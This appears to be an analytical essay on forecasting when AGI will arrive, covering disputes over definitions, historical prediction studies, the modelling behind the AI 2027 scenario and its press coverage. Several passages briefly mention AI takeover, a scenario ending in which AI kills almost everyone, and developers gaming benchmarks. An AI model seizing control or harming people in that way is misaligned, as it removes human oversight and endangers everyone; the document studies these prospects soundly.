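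A single date is misleading because AI capabilities advance unevenly. If a definition requires AI to do every task, the date depends on the slowest capability, while a definition that requires only most tasks leaves out the slowest capabilities but makes the date depend on how the forecaster counts tasks. Neither date shows when AI will be able to do the work a particular hospital or bank needs, which could be long before or long after the system as a whole meets the definition.

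### "AGI is not a milestone"

The objection so far is that people date different events. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that no capability threshold leads to sudden effects. If they are right, even a perfect forecast of when a perfectly defined AGI will arrive would be little help in predicting what happens to society.

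Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the first atomic bomb. When the Manhattan Project reached its goal, the achievement was unmistakable and had an immediate effect on the war. They think AGI lacks both properties.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects won't be immediate because diffusion, the process by which people take up a technology, is slow. Companies have to build useful products, train workers and reorganise around them, and governments have to change laws. Electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to spread. Annual growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged under 3%, and was extraordinary because it lasted for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people will move to other tasks as machines take over some, so a machine that outperforms humans at today's work need not cause sudden mass unemployment.

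They similarly argue that the country that uses AI most widely would gain more than the first country to build AGI, which some people expect to dominate the rest. When they wrote, Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones, and the paper expected knowledge to keep spreading at about that speed.

When discussing catastrophe, they distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which depends on what people let it do. An AI that could run a laboratory has no power over one until somebody connects it to the equipment. They expect businesses and regulators to keep humans in control however capable AI becomes.

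Narayanan and Kapoor explain that definitions of AGI keep multiplying because people care about its effects on the world, but testers can examine only the system. OpenAI's definition, about outperforming humans at economically valuable work, describes an effect. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on people, which no laboratory test can determine. A definition based on a benchmark is easier to test, but developers can optimise for the benchmark without making the system useful. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can recognise AGI only in retrospect, once they have seen whether the expected effects followed.

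The diffusion argument is strong where an effect depends on millions of organisations changing how they work, but much weaker where one organisation can act alone. A single agency could use Dafoe's examples, AI that is superhuman at hacking or surveillance, in the week they became available, without a decade of retraining staff. AI research is another example, since the company that builds the system is also its first user.

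Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They doubt that AI can speed up its own development without limit, because data, computing power and fashions among researchers would still constrain it. But they say they could be wrong, and that such a feedback loop could bring sudden changes even if wider diffusion stayed slow. They therefore want early-warning systems for it, though they don't think definitions of AGI capture it.

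Evidence since then has made their exception more important. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for the share of its research and development that AI did by itself under only broad human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The paper also reports tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. The percentages are a company's figures about its own product, and the paper notes that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. Still, an increase that large in five months is far faster than the spread of electricity. If it continues, people could learn a good deal about what happens next from the date when AI takes over AI research.

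Even the date when AI research is automated would be blurry, because AI takes over the work gradually. One person might call the research automated when AI does 50% of it, and another might wait until no human has anything useful to add. But when AI's share is rising this fast, their dates would differ by months rather than decades. A vague definition matters less the faster AI moves between such thresholds.

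### The hikers and the cloud

Ord makes a related point by comparing AGI to a cloud around a mountain, and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers who see the cloud from the ground are right to bring ropes for the poor visibility. But the haze thickens so gradually as they climb that nobody can say at which step they entered the cloud. Ord thinks the two concepts are similarly helpful for planning from a distance but much less helpful near the edge, and that AI development has already reached the haze.

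He chose the threshold for his own forecast because he thinks it matters for plans and careers. His examples of changes that would meet it include a possible takeover, a doubled rate of progress, and AI making half of all people permanently unemployable.

A commenter on Ord's essay objected that these examples differ from one another and that each is vague. The commenter asked how anyone would establish that AI "could" take over, and what distinguishes permanently unemployable people from those who are out of work. The commenter expected disputes over Ord's threshold to last for years, like the disputes over AGI, and asked for measurable milestones.

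Ord agreed that his examples were vague and could happen at different times. But he knew of no precise definition that would serve the same purpose, which is to estimate the deadline for work on AI to have its effect, such as the date by which researchers must have solved alignment. A forecaster who predicts a measurable event, such as AI being able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, must still estimate how that event relates to the deadline. She may also spend most of her effort on the last 1% of jobs, some of which people might reserve for humans because of legal responsibility or personal relationships.

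Gruetzemacher's survey supports Ord on this last point. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% of tasks doubled the predicted wait, and little about alignment probably depends on those last tasks. The second estimate can matter even more. If the deadline for alignment might fall anywhere from three years before AI can replace 99% of remote jobs to ten years after, then knowing the exact date for the jobs would still leave a 13-year range for the deadline.

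Ord's median forecast for transformative AI is 2038, but people may have no way to agree by then on whether he was right, because an AI that could take over but doesn't looks much like one that couldn't. His three examples might also arrive decades apart, so 2038 could be right for one and badly wrong for another. This makes it hard for Ord to learn much from the result, and for others to decide how far to trust his next forecast.

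A forecaster can combine the two positions by forecasting a measurable event and separately stating how long before or after it she expects the thing she cares about. The second estimate will be rough, but Ord has to make it anyway when he picks a year, and stating it lets others disagree with it.

### Has AGI already arrived?

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment arguing that the best current AI should count as AGI. Gary Marcus and two colleagues replied in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. Marcus thinks "AGI" originally meant that flexibility.

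The argument resumed in September over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The ARC Prize Foundation tested the model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments that humans can solve completely. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores from the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of its work. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation said that it was not claiming Astra was AGI, and Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI.

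The episode suggests that a measurable threshold might not end the argument. People could agree on the test and still disagree about which software the model may use while taking it. The organisation whose test has "AGI" in its name also did not treat a nearly perfect score as proof of AGI.

People who believe that AGI has arrived also struggle to say when. *AGI is Here* argues that current models are "minimum viable AGI", just general enough to deserve the label, though they lack robot bodies and a full ability to keep learning. The essay acknowledges that AGI might have arrived with the release of Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 or Claude Code.

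Researchers can disagree about when AGI arrives even when they share a definition of it. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, AGI was defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. In this small poll, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. Slightly more respondents said that AI can already improve itself recursively (26.2%) than said that AGI exists, so at least some must separate that ability from AGI, as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

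This kind of disagreement undermines scoring, because a forecaster's score then depends on the judge as well as on the AI. Imagine that in 2023 a forecaster gave AGI a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2026. If the judge decides that it has arrived, her Brier score is 0.09, which is good. If the judge decides that it hasn't, her score is 0.49, which is worse than the 0.25 she would have got by saying 50%.

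It also changes what she should forecast. Let *q* be the chance that a randomly chosen judge says AGI has arrived, and let *p* be her forecast. Her expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Normally she would score best by reporting what she believes about AI, but here she scores best by predicting what the judge will say. With judges like the researchers in the Cybernews poll, her best forecast is about 22%, even if she is certain that AGI exists.

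The Forecasting Research Institute asks how likely it is that most of its panel will agree that AGI exists by a given date. This gives the question a clear answer, but readers can easily mistake a forecast of the panel's opinion for a forecast of AI. The institute had to revise its report on an early survey after readers found an error involving this kind of framing.

Companies have had to face this problem in their contracts. According to *Why there is no AGI*, an essay critical of the concept of AGI, Microsoft and OpenAI had a clause that let OpenAI's board declare AGI achieved and withdraw Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that AI companies have strong incentives to make such declarations. In April 2026, according to the essay, Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the clause with a fixed date in 2032.

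## How reliable have dated forecasts been?

Unless AGI is already here, every forecast that named a year for its arrival has either failed or not yet come due. This record would look bad even if the forecasters were good. For example, if AGI arrives in 2035, a 1990 forecast that it was 45 years away will turn out to be exactly right, but in 2026 that forecast is still unresolved.

### Ninety-five old predictions

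The best-known study of past AI forecasts is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). It used a database of 257 AI predictions made from 1950 onwards, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had compiled from the literature. Of these predictions, 95 were about when a machine would match human cognitive performance.

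Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year so that he could compare them. When a predictor gave a range, he used the midpoint, and when a predictor gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. If a predictor dated only a lesser or greater kind of AI, he used that date unchanged. This made the predictions easy to plot but discarded any uncertainty the predictors had expressed, so the study can't show whether their ranges were reliable.

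Predicted dates were often fifty years apart. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, calculated a standard deviation of 26 years, excluding dates after 2100. More than a third of the predictions (34 of 95) placed AI between 16 and 25 years in the future. That range is attractive because it is close enough to make the predictor's work matter but too distant for her to be proved wrong during her career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested another explanation, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 gave a date within five years of the expected death.

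The study's most quotable finding was that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a spreadsheet error. In a post with the same title, Sotala (2016) agreed that a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data had led to a flawed conclusion. He added that Grace could catch the error only because the data were public. Gruetzemacher was still citing the finding in 2019 as a reason to distrust experts. The correction removes this evidence that experts predict no better than other people, though it doesn't show that they predict better.

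Armstrong and Sotala also looked separately at the 15 predictions that had already failed. Because these followed the same pattern as the full set, Armstrong and Sotala inferred that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. If equal numbers of people in 1980, 1990 and 2000 said that AI was 10, 20 or 30 years away, then by the end of 2010 all the predictions from 1980 would have failed, along with two-thirds of those from 1990 and one-third of those from 2000. Half of the failures would be ten-year predictions, although only a third of all the predictions were. Failed predictions would therefore include a larger share of short-range ones even if people kept predicting in the same way. If the failures look like the full set, the later predictions must differ from the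 earlier ones.

When AI Impacts compared the predictions directly, those from before and after 2000 gave similar waits. The exceptions were six predictions from before 1980, all shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. AI Impacts considers the similar waits weaker evidence than they seem that people ignored what happened in the intervening decades, because some reasonable probability distributions give the same wait even after time has passed. Forecaster A, who said "eight years" both before and after four uneventful years, had such a distribution.

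The sample is another weakness. Muehlhauser (2016) sorted 65 individual forecasts from the collection and found that 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Only three of the published forecasts were made between 1971 and 1992. Someone with contacts in a different community might have compiled a quite different history. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a corrected version of the collection, also shows that AGI researchers expected AGI sooner than other AI researchers did.

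### The early optimists

Muehlhauser also tracked down the famous predictions from the field's first decades. He concluded that early optimism about AI was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that the best-known quotations exaggerate it. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald". Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. But in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs that involve rough physical surroundings or face-to-face contact with customers.

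The mathematician I. J. Good is a better test case because he repeated his forecast and gave margins of error. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, or between about 1972 and 1989. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. His targets weren't identical, but both ranges passed without the machine he predicted, so even his margins of error were far too narrow.

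Michie's 1972 poll has held up better. According to Muehlhauser, 27% of the computer scientists expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. Unless such a machine already existed in 2022, only the last group, the largest, can still be right. AI Impacts found that the poll's median forecast was the third most distant when compared with ten surveys made since 2005. The scientists who made bold public statements in those years seem to have been more optimistic than their colleagues.

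Even a careful plan by capable researchers could be badly wrong. The researchers who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, hoped that ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues considered the proposal sensible. The researchers had built computers and developed theories of computing, and they broke the problem into parts and discussed the difficulties. But computers could already do calculations that only very able people could manage, so there was little reason to expect that understanding an English sentence, which any child can do, would be harder. A reader in 1956 could hardly have found the error by judging the quality of the proposal's reasoning.

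### What research on forecasting can add

Forecasts on other subjects might show how far ahead people can forecast reliably. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for studies of forecasts made at least ten years in advance and found it difficult to learn much from them. Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 said that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and it is unclear whether any machine of that time, such as a chess computer, qualifies. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can check whether they were calibrated. Without a simple method for comparison, such as extending the existing trend, it is also hard to tell a skilled forecaster from one who chose easy questions.

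Muehlhauser's review also weakens a claim that Gruetzemacher relied on, that even superforecasters do no better than chance beyond five years. Most questions in the tournament that identified the superforecasters looked only one to six months ahead. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had asked about longer periods in an earlier study of experts. Accuracy in that study fell towards chance on questions of three to five years, though by less than Muehlhauser had assumed from hearing people cite the result. Only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock published the results in 2005. Nobody had shown whether forecasts that far ahead do better than chance.

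There is still good reason to expect forecasts of AI to be unreliable. Studies of expertise have found that people judge well when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right. An AI forecaster is predicting a unique event and may wait decades for the result. MIRI concluded from this research that experts should perform poorly, and it passed on the advice that anyone's gut feeling about the date is probably wrong. Armstrong and Sotala suggest that forecasters can partly remedy this by breaking the problem into parts and making interim predictions that can soon be checked.

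### How current forecasts have moved

Recent forecasts have moved in both directions.

| Forecast | Earlier date | Later date | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | April 2027 (in August 2025) | August 2028 (in July 2026) | 16 months later |
| AI Impacts survey, machines better at every task | 2047 (2023 survey) | 2042 (2024 survey) | 5 years earlier |
| Kokotajlo, AI that automates coding | late 2029 | mid-2028 (in April 2026) | about 18 months earlier |

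The Metaculus date slipped by 16 months over 11 months, so the wait grew from 20 months to 25. Part of this slip is expected, because a median forecast moves later as time passes without the event. If Metaculus users had been as uncertain as forecaster A, relative to the length of the wait, the passage of time alone would have moved their date by about 12 months. Something else must explain the other four months, such as disappointing progress on the question's particular tests or doubts about whether anyone will run them.

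The survey's new date is already almost two years old, and the AI Futures Project has moved its dates earlier again since April.

Large changes in a forecast show that the forecaster's earlier view, her later view, or both were wrong. But changing a forecast isn't a fault in itself, because a forecaster should change her mind when she learns something. Suppose she gives a probability *p* that AGI will arrive by the end of 2030 and revises it as she learns more, until the answer is known and her probability is 0 or 1. If she uses information well, her expected change is always zero, so the squares of all her changes should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*). A higher average total would suggest that she changes her forecast too much.

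If a forecaster starts at 50% and updates rationally, the squares of her changes in probability should add up to 0.25 on average by the time the question is resolved. If she goes from 50% to 20%, back to 50%, down to 20% and up to 50% again, the squares of those four changes already add up to 0.36, and the question is still open. One high total proves little, but totals that were too high across many questions would mean she overreacts to news. The check requires her probabilities for a fixed deadline, so it doesn't work for a forecaster who publishes only a median year.

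### Forecasts that have met reality

Forecasts about nearer events can already be compared with what happened. In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress on Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. Prieto (2023) reports in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* that 69 had clear answers by June 2023. A 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Language models then improved so quickly in 2022 and 2023 that most experts were surprised, according to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Anyone who had moved their forecasts later in response to the 2021 analysis would have been even more surprised.

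The direction of the error also varies with the task. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares forecast years for particular milestones with what happened. AI could write simple sorting programs in 2021, five years earlier than forecast. Experts had expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by mid-2021, but none did.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared its expert panel's forecasts with results on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming-contest problems. The median expert forecast that AI would solve 14% of the hard problems, and AI solved 33%. The comparison is only approximate, because the two figures may not be based on the same set of problems. But the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

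The AI Futures Project made the opposite error, expecting progress to be faster than it was. When it graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025, it found that progress had run at about 65% of the forecast pace, a figure it later revised to "more like 75%". The project was grading its own predictions, but it had little to gain from reporting that they were too aggressive.

This grade can be converted into a new date only by assuming that progress stays at the same fraction of the forecast pace. The scenario covers about 33 months, from its publication in April 2025 to the end of 2027. At 65% of the pace, the same events would take about 51 months and end in mid-2029, and at 75% they would take 44 months and end in late 2028. In the scenario, though, progress speeds up sharply once AI does much of the research. If that feedback is weaker than Kokotajlo and colleagues assumed, the lag could grow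 to many years, and if it is stronger, the lag could disappear.

A good grade for 2025 would not have validated the scenario's ending either. Over one year, a forecaster can do well by assuming that companies will keep doing what they are doing now. Over ten years, she also has to know whether money and electricity will run short and whether AI can do work that the benchmarks don't test. The institute's panel made a low forecast on programming problems, which suggests that its median of 2050 for AGI may be too late, but the test score doesn't show by how much.

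### How a curve can set the date

Since nobody can yet check a forecast of a distant date, people often judge the model that produced it. In 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal examined the code behind the timelines in *AI 2027* and argued that the results depended heavily on a curve with little evidence to support it.

One of the scenario's two methods starts from METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of the tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate, here 80%, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The model started with a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and doubled it every 4.5 months. The forecasters then chose the horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder, and Lifland chose a horizon of ten years.

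They thought it about equally likely that the horizon would keep doubling every 4.5 months or that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. In the second case, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05, and the next about 3.6. Infinitely many such doublings take only 45 months in total (4.5 ÷ 0.1), so AI reaches an infinite horizon in under four years, whatever horizon it started with.

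The table shows how long AI would take to reach Lifland's ten-year threshold on each curve, counting a year as 2,000 working hours. Unlike the full model, it leaves out AI speeding up research and the few months the superhuman coder would take to become cheap.

| Horizon in 2025 | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 19.5 years | 3.7 years |

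The choice of curve moves the date by three years. The second row deliberately starts from an absurd assumption, an AI that can complete only tasks of 15 billionths of a second and so can't do anything. On the steeper curve, this AI still becomes a superhuman coder only eight months after the real AI. When a Reddit user made this change in the full model, the most likely date was still the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035.

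A year of new data would barely help distinguish the curves. Starting from 15 minutes, the first gives a horizon of about 95 minutes after twelve months and the second about 115, and measurement error could easily hide that difference. Two forecasters could both predict the year well and still disagree by three years about when the superhuman coder will arrive.

titotal had further complaints. The forecasters had allowed for uncertainty about many inputs but had fixed the 10% at a single value without explaining why. Many other curves also rise faster than an exponential, and a recent acceleration doesn't show which of them is right. One argument for acceleration even pointed the wrong way. The forecasters had noted that companies now release models sooner after training them. If so, part of the apparent speed-up comes from earlier release, and the underlying progress was slower than it looked.

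Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that several criticisms were correct. They dropped the argument about release dates, apologised for a graph that misrepresented a typical run of the model, and paid titotal $500. They agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but they found titotal's alternative less plausible and defended the idea behind their own. They said that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks, because someone who can manage a century of work has few new skills left to learn. If that is right, each doubling of task length should eventually become easier. They also said that without this effect, the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would fall significantly but stay above 10%.

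The forecasters and titotal disagreed most about whether a model like this is worth publishing. Lifland thought it was the least bad one available, and that leaving out important factors for lack of data would be worse than estimating them. He tried not to tune the inputs to fit what he already believed, but admitted that he probably had to some extent. One reader replied that if the result is so sensitive to inputs chosen by intuition, the forecaster might as well draw the graph by hand. That is too harsh, since Kokotajlo moved his own median to 2028 in significant part because of the model, which a hand-drawn graph could not have made him do. But the model's precision adds little to the forecast, because the date mostly follows from what the forecasters believe about growth.

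Both curves also rest on the assumption that AI advances by steady effort. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish this "grind", whose results people can predict fairly well, from insight, which people can't predict. Hardly anyone tries to predict the year a mathematician will prove a famous conjecture, for example. The reader who objected to the graph thinks AGI still needs missing ideas, and therefore prefers a forecast in which the chance of arrival is the same every year. If that chance is 5%, the median wait is about 13.5 years, and it stays that long until AGI arrives. A trend line can't show whether an idea is missing, so a forecaster has to decide that before choosing a curve.

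### Does disagreement require a broad forecast?

Ord argues from the disagreement among experts, without trying to decide which model is best. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, while Ege Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. Both are informed, and both sides have changed their views as evidence came in, yet they still disagree. Someone who adopts a narrow range of years has to believe that people whose forecasts fall outside it are very unlikely to see things more clearly than she does. Ord replies that among equals, the other person sees more clearly half the time. He adds that the experts come from different fields and bring kinds of evidence that no single person can weigh. He concludes that everyone should hold a broad distribution over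 possible dates.

Disagreement among experts should widen a reader's forecast. In an invented example, three experts expect AGI in 2030, 2038 and 2045, each with a standard deviation of 4 years. A reader who trusts them equally has a standard deviation of 7.3 years, because she also has to allow for the differences between them. If she has strong reasons to favour the first expert and gives him 90% of the weight, her standard deviation is still 5.4 years. With better evidence, she can justify a narrower range than equal weighting gives, but her range stays wider than the favoured expert's as long as she gives the others some chance of being right.

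Ord's argument depends on the experts being peers, meaning that they are about equally well informed and equally likely to be right. Nobody has shown that they are, and it would be hard to show without a track record of resolved forecasts. But the missing record supports Ord's argument as much as it weakens it, because it also prevents any one expert from proving that she is more reliable than the rest. Credentials are a poor substitute for a track record. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI methods of the day, and computer scientists mostly ignored or misrepresented him. Muehlhauser read the critique fifty years later and judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He also admitted that he might not have bothered to read it at the time.

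The experts' views are not independent either, since they read one another's forecasts. A commenter on Ord's essay, who gave full automation of AI research a 50% chance within five years, said that he usually states a view close to his own judgement before deferring to other people, so that forecasters don't end up repeating views that were themselves copied. After deferring, his distribution becomes a bit wider and its median later. If all the experts rely on the same faulty data, the truth may lie outside the range of their forecasts, so a reader should be less certain than the spread suggests. The spread can also exaggerate disagreement, because forecasters use different definitions. Amodei and Erdil were dating different events, so some of the gap between their forecasts isn't disagreement about AI.

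Someone inside an AI company may have better evidence than outsiders, such as results from a model nobody else has tested. That could justify a more precise forecast for the next year or so. The evidence is much less useful for predicting whether progress will continue for a decade. Outsiders can't check it, and they also have to consider that the company benefits when people believe its product is about to change the world. Amodei's window runs to the end of 2027, so his forecast will soon be tested, unlike Erdil's.

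Ord's argument is strong against a narrow forecast that rests on one person's confidence, but it doesn't establish how broad a forecast should be. The three experts in the example justify a standard deviation of about seven years, which is far too small to support Ord's own 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. To justify that interval, he also needs the experts' own wide distributions and his doubts about all of them.

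### Refusing to name a year

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who has warned about AI for more than two decades, rejects naming particular years, which he calls "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He has intuitions about timing, but he fears that turning them into probabilities and relying on the numbers would make his reasoning worse. He also says timelines have not been good for his mental health and worries that other people may cope with them less well than he does.

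Ord wants forecasters to publish the whole curve, whereas Yudkowsky distrusts putting intuitions into numbers, which a curve requires even more than a date. His objection is hard to test because nobody can compare his unspoken intuitions with the probabilities he declined to write down. Other people also can't correct those intuitions the way titotal corrected the model behind *AI 2027*.

Yudkowsky never gave a dated forecast of his own, but he did say in which direction he thought another forecast was wrong. Ajeya Cotra had built a model that estimated the arrival of transformative AI partly from comparisons with biology, such as the amount of computation in a human lifetime or in all of evolution. Yudkowsky told her that neither of them knew the answer and that her premises were clearly false, but that if she insisted on knowing the direction of her error, her timelines were too long. A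 critic later pointed out that he had also made a bet about 2030 with the economist Bryan Caplan, and that he argued against late dates far more often than early ones. From this, the critic inferred that Yudkowsky's median for AI capable of destroying humanity was 2028 to 2030. The critic also thought there was close to an even chance that such AI would arrive after 2037, in which case Cotra's published forecast would turn out better than his implied one.

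## What happens when a forecast is published under a year?

*AI 2027* is the obvious example, because many people know the forecast only by its title. Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published the scenario on 3 April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates coding in early 2027, and by December its AI is far better than any human at every mental task. In one ending the AI kills almost everyone in 2030, and in the other the company slows down and humans keep control.

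### Why the authors chose 2027

When Kokotajlo and Lifland began the first draft in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. Lifland recalled the reasoning in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps. Companies had done little training on such tasks, and he thought a few more orders of magnitude of that training might be enough.

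Lifland's median at that point was 2038, according to the history of both men's forecasts that the AI Futures Project later published. Over the next fifteen months their dates moved towards each other. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, so neither thought AGI more likely than not by the end of 2027.

Kokotajlo has since said that the group considered setting the story about a year later. They decided against it because rewriting it would have taken a lot of time and hardly changed the implications. They also wanted the story to represent his view rather than a compromise, and his co-authors found 2027 plausible enough to go along. That date was also close to the year most of them thought most likely, which one author later put at 2027 or 2028.

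The way they wrote the story also favoured an early date. They started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next. Lifland gives the example of drastic events that have a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always picks the most likely next step will never include one, yet the chance of at least one happening in the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 is 63%. Such surprises can delay progress by more than they can speed it up, so a story that leaves them out tends to finish too soon.

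### Where the authors put the caveats

On the website, Kokotajlo and colleagues opened by describing the scenario as their "best guess". In a footnote to that sentence, which readers had to open to see, they wrote that they disagreed somewhat about timelines, that their median was somewhat later than the story, and that the story showed "something like our mode".

Further down, Kokotajlo and colleagues warned in a box that their forecast was much less well grounded after 2026. But in the same box they called AI's progress during 2027 "roughly our median guess", and added that it could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster. They seem to have meant the speed of progress once AI was doing much of the research, not the date when that would start. A reader who skipped the footnote could easily have concluded that 2027 was their median date.

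In the foreword to the PDF edition, Kokotajlo and colleagues admitted that much of the scenario was guesswork, but they didn't mention a mode or a median. The scenario has two endings, and Lifland told AXRP that the group had worried a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. However, both endings branch from the same events in late 2027, so they show uncertainty about the outcome but not the timing.

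### How the press reported it

The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times column from the week of the launch, contains neither "mode" nor "median". The columnist wrote that the forecasters expected AI to surpass human intelligence in the next two to three years, and quoted Kokotajlo's prediction that AI would be better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so". Kokotajlo later said he had explained to the columnist that his median was somewhat later, and hadn't expected people to make so much of the difference. If so, the columnist omitted the explanation, but the prediction he quoted was no more cautious than his column.

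Six weeks after the launch, Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo for the same newspaper in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. The headline was "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination".

More confusion followed when the forecasts changed. In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that he now told people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". On 22 November, more than seven months after publication, the authors added a note to the website's introduction explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year (the mode). In December the AI Futures Project finished a new forecasting model, and several newspapers reported its results as a retreat, including the Guardian, under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity".

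In January 2026 the AI Futures Project responded with a list of errors in the press coverage. It objected that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied that the authors were confident about 2027. It also found that several newspapers had compared the mode of the old forecast with the new model's output at median settings, as if the two were the same measure. Several had also attributed a date on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although the page labeled the settings behind it as Lifland's.

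The AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame, since it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first and wrote to the contact address of each publication. One replied, and denied that anything in its article was wrong.

These mix-ups can shift the apparent forecast by years. The table uses the two men's published medians for AGI and, by the project's convention, treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year.

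| Comparison | Earlier date | Later date | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's old median with his new one | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
| The year in the title with Kokotajlo's new median | 2027 | December 2030 | 3.5 years |
| Lifland's old median with his new one | 2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years |
| The year in the title with Lifland's new median | 2027 | January 2035 | 7.5 years |

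A journalist who made the last comparison and attributed both dates to Kokotajlo would report a delay three times as long as the real one. The most likely year had moved the least, and Lifland told AXRP that it was still around 2028 or 2029 for both him and Kokotajlo.

Close readers made mistakes too. One person checking the scenario's predictions against events wrote that the authors had repeatedly called the scenario faster than their mode. One of the authors replied that they had compared it to their median.

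### Do readers take a year as a promise?

A commenter on Ord's essay argued that the authors should have picked a later year, between 2028 and 2030. Even 2030 sounds absurdly soon to most people. The commenter expected that if 2027 passed without superhuman AI, many of them would decide that the forecasters are always wrong and ignore the warning as well as the date.

By Kokotajlo's and Lifland's own figures at publication, an uneventful 2027 was more likely than not. It would be only weak evidence against Kokotajlo's forecast, and weaker still against Lifland's, but someone who knows only the title will count it as a failure. Reports from January 2026 suggest that this worry is reasonable. Kokotajlo's median had moved by two and a half years, a modest change for a forecast with such a wide spread, but some journalists treated it as the collapse of a prediction he had never made with confidence.

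Nobody can say whether the whole warning will lose credibility, because 2027 hasn't begun. In the AXRP interview, Lifland put Kokotajlo's chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at about 20%, even though the medians had moved later. That date has since come to look somewhat more plausible. Both men moved their medians earlier again in April, and in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) the AI Futures Project estimated that the world was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Anyone who dismissed the warning when the dates moved later in January would have done so shortly before they moved earlier again.

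Lifland agrees that the name drew attention to the year. He told AXRP that it was part of why people focused on timelines more than the group had anticipated, and that some readers fixed on 2027 exactly or were annoyed that it wasn't the authors' median. He still thinks many people moved in the right direction, towards believing that AI could advance very quickly.

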